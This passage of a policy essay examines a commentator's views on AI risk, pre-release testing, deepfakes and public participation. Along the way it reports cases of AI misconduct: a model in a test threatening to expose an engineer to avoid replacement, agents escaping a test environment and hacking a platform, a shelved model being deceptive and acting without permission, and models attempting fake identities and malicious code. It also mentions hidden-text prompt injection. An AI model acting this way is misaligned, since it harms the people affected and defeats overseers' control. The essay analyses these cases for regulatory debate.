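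It is hard to decide which side of her line a given system falls on. If superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, is one more step in technical evolution, she has conceded that it is coming. But it might instead be a product that companies can decline to build, which is Harris and Raskin's view. They want to keep developing narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, and not build general, autonomous ones that nobody knows how to control.

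Lord Hunt does too, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, which cites a late 2025 call for a prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public supports it. Bovell has apparently never said whether she would back that or any other pause in development. Her May 2026 essay *How The Enlightenment Ends* mentions "slow it down" and "speed it up" as competing positions and adopts neither. Her distinction is compatible with both.

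She calls part of this inevitable, which matters because people rarely organise against something they have been told will happen anyway. Carissa Véliz's argument on The Maybe, that a confident prediction can work as a command, applies here too.

### Electricity, email and machines with goals

When Bovell wants to calm an audience, she usually turns to history. For example, she has compared AI to electricity and to the internet in the early days of email. She told Refinery29 that Congress was already discussing AI, whereas rules for social media took about a decade and rules for seat belts took 15 years.

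These comparisons are common among moderates. Ethan Mollick, who studies technology and innovation, told the Boston radio station WBUR (2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and said people needed to "take some charge" of where it goes. The comparisons are useful for thinking about jobs and schools. An office manager in 1995 couldn't have guessed how email would change the working day, and people today probably can't guess how AI will change it either.

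These analogies are much weaker for loss of control, because neither electricity nor email pursues goals. Harris and Raskin told Winfrey about a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a simulated company's emails. Claude found that engineers planned to replace it and that the lead engineer was having an affair, and it wrote a message threatening to expose him. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the behaviour has no parallel in the history of electricity.

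Extinction also differs from the danger that seat belts address. Car makers and governments learnt from crashes, each of which left nearly everyone in the world alive. A 15-year delay in regulation is tolerable for a danger of that kind, but an extinction would leave nobody to regulate.

Bovell's best reply would be that goal-seeking is part of the technology's form, which she says people can choose. Companies decide whether to build a system that answers questions or one that acts on its own for days with access to email and money. They also control the chips and electricity it runs on. On this view the comparison still holds, because society must decide where AI may operate, much as it decided where to run high-voltage lines.

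That reply depends on people understanding what they have built, but Bovell herself writes in *How The Enlightenment Ends* that nobody can fully account for how today's AI systems reach their outputs, or knows why they work as well as they do. By contrast, physicists had a good theory of electricity before most homes were wired. If engineers can't tell what goal a system is pursuing, they can't be sure they have chosen its form. Competition also weakens the reply, because one company's decision not to build autonomous systems doesn't bind its rivals.

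The danger also doesn't depend entirely on machines having goals of their own. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic problem is the power superintelligence would give people, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He thinks many people find a rogue AI implausible and then wrongly dismiss the whole risk. His argument weakens the case for tracing the fear to Hollywood, because a perfectly obedient system could still help somebody design a weapon.

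### Slow harm and sudden catastrophe

Bovell returned to the subject on 16 April 2026, three weeks after the Winfrey episode, when she interviewed Joy Buolamwini. According to Bovell's podcast notes, Buolamwini explains that by AI that could "kill us slowly" she means long-term, systemic harm that limits people's opportunities, reinforces inequality and gradually changes society, without a single dramatic event. The episode has a chapter of just over a minute called "Existential Risk vs. Systemic Harm", followed by four and a half minutes on the idea of AI killing slowly. Bovell listened sympathetically to Buolamwini's argument and has long quoted her on bias, but she doesn't adopt the phrase as her own in the notes.

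The two kinds of harm are hard to compare. A sudden catastrophe would hit everyone at once and might be irreversible, and the evidence for it comes from theory and from tests like Anthropic's. Slow harm is already happening and falls mostly on people with little power. A hospital's biased program might delay some patients' treatment by a few months, and a few of them would die early as a result. Their deaths wouldn't make the news, but an auditor could find the pattern and the hospital could fix the program. Society can limit what companies build to guard against catastrophe and also require audits and a way to appeal to address slow harm. The Hoes and Gilardi experiments suggest that the public can worry about both.

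Slow change could also lead to a permanent loss of control, even if no AI system rebels. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that as AI takes over more of the work in companies, governments and culture, those institutions may stop needing people and so stop serving them.

Bovell's Enlightenment essay comes close to that idea. It takes its title from a 2018 article by Henry Kissinger, who feared that people would abandon their own reasoning for the convenience of algorithms. It also draws on a later book by Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, who warn that people may come to accept a model's answers as they once accepted religious authority. Bovell asks whether people can use AI to understand the world better "without crowning it".

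She wrote the essay after an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Outside mathematicians confirmed the proof, and they could check each step without knowing how the model had found it, so the example is less worrying than the essay's argument. The danger she describes is greater when an answer comes with no steps to check, such as a program's score for a job applicant or a loan.

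## What rules she wants and who should write them

### Testing before release

Bovell wants outsiders to test AI products before they reach the public. She argued for this in her 2023 interview with Girlboss, and it is still her clearest proposal for regulation. A job applicant can't see how a program reached her score, but an outside tester could run thousands of applications through it and see whom it rejects.

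Bovell argues that AI companies have a conflict of interest, because they are almost the only ones able to evaluate their products and they profit from releasing them. People who work on safety either do so "from the sidelines" or work in-house, which she thinks leaves them compromised. She compares AI to medicine, where a company can invent whatever it likes but can't suddenly put a new drug on the market. AI companies could likewise keep inventing, but they would have to wait to release a product until independent researchers had evaluated it and added safeguards. This is also her answer to the complaint that safety slows innovation, since only deployment would have to wait.

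The comparison is now common. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that one of the "godfathers of AI" made it in October and added aviation to it.

But medicine is a weaker precedent for independent testing than Bovell suggests. Drug companies run and pay for most trials of their own products. A regulator sets the rules, examines the data and decides whether the drug goes on sale. Bovell also asks for independent researchers to evaluate AI systems, but she doesn't say who would pay them or whether they could block a release. An auditor paid by the company also has a conflict of interest, because it wants to be hired again.

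### Her standards, applied to hiring

When Girlboss asked Bovell for minimum standards, she named fairness, interpretability, privacy, reliability, security, transparency and accountability, and phrased most of them as questions someone could ask about a system.

A tester could start with fairness. If 30% of men and 21% of women score above 70, women pass at 0.7 times the men's rate, and US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Interpretability means finding out why women score lower. Perhaps the program marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which are more common among mothers. Reliability means that high scorers turn out to be good at the job. This is hard to check because the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

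For privacy, the tester would ask whose old applications trained the program and whether those applicants agreed. In Speakers Spotlight's published version of her 2023 comments to the broadcaster TVO, Bovell said other countries should "absolutely" copy the EU's right to be forgotten, which lets people ask companies to delete their data. Deleting an application from a company's files doesn't remove what the program has already learnt from it.

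Security means guarding against tricks such as hiding white text that instructs the program to give full marks. Security has since become a larger theme for Bovell, whose 2026 essay *Everything Runs on Software. None of It Is Secure* opens with the WannaCry attack that forced British hospitals to cancel operations. Transparency means that applicants know a program scored them, and accountability means that someone it wrongly rejects can recover what they lost.

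The checklist is useful, but it doesn't set a threshold for passing, and some of its standards conflict. For example, a tester can't measure fairness without knowing applicants' sex and race, but a strict privacy rule might stop the company from collecting that information.

New York City already requires something similar. Since 2023, employers there have needed a yearly independent bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, which weakens the requirement and meant the researchers couldn't tell how many were breaking the law.

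Bovell wants accountability so that people harmed by an AI error can recover their losses, and so that companies build more carefully because they expect to pay for mistakes. In hiring, the employer and the software company can each blame the other. A US federal court has let rejected applicants sue the software company Workday directly, although it hasn't yet decided whether Workday discriminated. New EU product liability rules that explicitly include software are due to apply from 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't compensate someone for a lost job. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

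### Where AI differs from a medicine

Bovell's proposal fits specialised tools better than general ones. Hiring software is easier to test because the tester knows what it is for. A chatbot that people use for homework, contracts and grief has no measure equivalent to the number of deaths in each group of a heart drug trial. Regulators could still test a general model for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, but passing those tests wouldn't show that it is safe for everything else.

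A medicine's formula also stays much the same after approval. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's change log (2026), within four weeks the company had added information on two related models, corrected some health results after finding a faulty test set-up, and described "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Testing the model as a chatbot in early September would give little evidence of how an agent would behave when working unattended at the end of the month. The US Food and Drug Administration partly addresses this problem by letting makers of AI medical devices get some future changes approved in advance, which makes devices a better comparison than drugs.

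The most serious problem is that an AI system can do damage before anybody releases it. The journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported in September that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes during internal testing.

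A rule about release wouldn't have stopped any of this. Medicine also regulates earlier stages. A company generally needs permission before it gives an experimental drug to its first volunteer, and laboratories must contain dangerous germs. Applying the same idea to AI would mean regulating training and internal use, which goes further than Bovell's advice to "innovate, solve all the things" and hold back only the release.

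Delaying the release of AI tools can also harm people. On The Oprah Podcast, a former smoker said her surgeon would probably have watched a nodule in her lung for another three to six months, but AI software rated it likely to be cancer, and a biopsy confirmed that it was. A long delay in releasing that software could have seriously harmed her. But such diagnostic software normally needs a regulator's clearance in the United States, so her story also suggests that checks before release needn't keep useful tools from patients.

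### OpenAI's shelved model

The best recent evidence against Bovell's view of in-house testers comes from OpenAI, where they can evidently stop a release. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September, reported that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within weeks. In OpenAI's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks alone, so OpenAI was giving up a more capable product.

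OpenAI's cancelled launch doesn't show that companies can be trusted to test themselves. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and made the decision, and a rival with the same results could have gone ahead. Zeff calls the decision rare. That might mean that few models deserve to be stopped, or that companies seldom stop the ones that do, and an outsider can't tell which from a single case.

Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections before the release. The decision to release the model may well have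 been right, but the company itself judged both the danger and its own protections.

Outside testers do find problems when companies give them access. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, according to Axios. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. This supports Bovell's call for independent evaluation, although the companies might have found the same behaviour themselves.

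### What the law requires

No US federal law requires outside testing of a general AI model before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework for early government access to models (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). The order rules out using the framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Jenner & Block, *New AI Executive Order*).

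The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models under voluntary agreements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the centre focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which leaves out most of Bovell's list. CIO Dive reports that the centre's parent agency announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, then took the announcement down. California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the laws leave most of the testing to the developers.

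EU law goes further. It requires makers of the most powerful general models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements and run its own evaluations. Companies can still do the required testing themselves. A voluntary code of practice commits signatories to using independent evaluators, with exceptions, but Meta refused to sign it.

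Hiring software counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, yet its maker generally certifies its own compliance. The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. In May, Skadden (2026) expected an amending law, the AI Omnibus, to change the timetable before the original deadline. Transparency rules were in effect by 3 August, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI regulation*. They address Bovell's demand that people know when they are dealing with AI.

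The Commission may be moving closer to her main proposal. Autonomous Signal's July podcast episode *From Rome to Brussels* (2026) describes a new action plan that commits the Commission to testing frontier models before they reach the market. But a plan doesn't oblige a company to wait for the results.

### Deepfakes and anonymity

Bovell told Refinery29 in February 2024 that governments could ban non-consensual intimate deepfakes "across the board", with consistent rules on what people may create. Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager who campaigned for it, appeared on the same episode of The Oprah Podcast as Bovell. When Berry was 14, a classmate used an AI app to turn innocent photographs of her and eight friends into fake nudes and spread them on social media, and the police told her mother they could do nothing.

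The Act makes it a crime to publish such images, punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act falls slightly short of what Bovell wants because it mostly punishes publishing the images, while she would also ban creating them. Britain has made creating them an offence. Skadden also mentions new prohibitions in the EU, and techieray, a newsletter on AI law, lists amendments covering intimate images in Hawaii and New York. Victims have far more protection than when Bovell spoke, but it still depends on where they live. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that the 48-hour deadline will lead platforms to remove lawful material to be safe.

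Bovell's other remedy is to make anonymous users accountable. She compared social media to a restaurant, where customers don't wear name tags but can be held responsible if they harass people. This is milder than requiring everybody to use a real name, because a platform could know who its users are and disclose a name only when a court orders it.

Even that requires a platform to collect identities, which can leak. South Korea began requiring large websites to verify users' identities in 2007. Its communications regulator found that the share of malicious comments fell by less than one percentage point. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular sites, and the constitutional court struck the law down in 2012. Whistleblowers, people hiding from violent partners and gay teenagers in hostile families would have the most to lose from a leak, or from a government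 that asked for names too readily.

Tracing users would help when nobody knows who made an image. It wouldn't have helped Berry much, because she knew which classmate had done it, but there was no law against it.

### AI literacy instead of bans

Bovell wants schools to teach AI rather than ban it. She told Refinery29 that when ChatGPT appeared, some public schools, including in New York, banned it, while private schools brought in teachers to show pupils how to use it. She argued that the bans put already disadvantaged children further behind. New York City dropped its ban within months. Bovell also told TVO that education exists to prepare students for tomorrow's economy, most of which will involve AI.

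Bovell's call for pupils to learn to use AI tools "safely" fits the findings of *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). In the study, nearly a thousand Turkish high school students received different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without one, but scored 17% lower on an exam once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. These results are a good argument against unsupervised access, but they don't support a complete ban.

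She also wants lessons in spotting deepfakes, which look less promising. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies and found that people's average accuracy was about 55%, not reliably better than guessing. Bovell told TVO that deepfakes might also make people stop believing true things, and lessons that teach pupils to look for fakes everywhere could make that worse. Teaching them to check where a picture came from would probably help more.

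### What taking part would mean

Bovell says people don't need technical skill to help steer AI. But specialists still have to check, for example, whether a program's explanation is the real reason for its score, so the public needs a way to work with them.

She told Girlboss that the public, companies, government, community groups and non-profits should all help set the rules. She said the people building AI mustn't lead the conversation about protections for workers, and added, "It can't be a consultation." The published interview continues, "It's totally led by the government." The two quoted sentences may be a garbled version of a single thought, that government shouldn't just ask for opinions and then decide alone.

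Involving more people in AI policy doesn't guarantee that safety gets much attention. Only four of the thirty members of Canada's AI strategy task force focused on safety, one member writes in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026).

Most public exercises on AI are consultations. The United Nations' *Youth and AI Summit* (2026) was in New York on 12 August, for the age group Bovell most wants to reach. Its programme had panel discussions, then an interactive session to gather participants' input for a youth outcome document. That session began at 16:15, and the closing session, which presented the document, began at 17:30. Participants probably couldn't change much in 75 minutes, and no government has to follow what they wrote.

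An older experiment gave the public more influence. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic trained a small model on the results. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and was about as capable. When Anthropic released Claude 3 the next year, it said it had taken one principle on disability rights from the exercise. The public had some effect on Claude 3, but the company chose which suggestion to keep.

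A citizens' assembly would deal better with the need for expertise. Organisers pick members by lot, specialists brief them over several weekends, and the members then make recommendations, which a government can usually ignore.

Binding votes avoid that problem but need enough people to take part. Facebook once let users vote on its policies and promised to follow the result if 30% of them voted. In its last vote, in December 2012, about 670,000 people voted out of roughly a billion. Nearly nine in ten opposed the company's changes, which included abolishing the votes, but Facebook went ahead because turnout was below 30%.

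Bovell hasn't said which of these she would choose. People can already take all the steps she recommended on The Oprah Podcast. When asked there about biased systems, she said policy did not yet enforce fixes. That suggests she would welcome stricter rules, but she named no bill. Her podcast notes from April 2026 call for a "participatory" transition in the job market without describing how people would take part. Her agency, Speakers Spotlight, says she has spoken at the United Nations 14 times and lists one address as "Combatting Online Harms for Youth", a title that fits her concerns but includes no proposal.

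She also doesn't appear to have taken a position on the June executive order, or on who should decide when the people involved disagree. For example, an independent tester might find the hiring program unfair, its maker might dispute the test method, and a union and an employers' group might take opposite sides. Under the rules for medicines, a regulator would settle the dispute.
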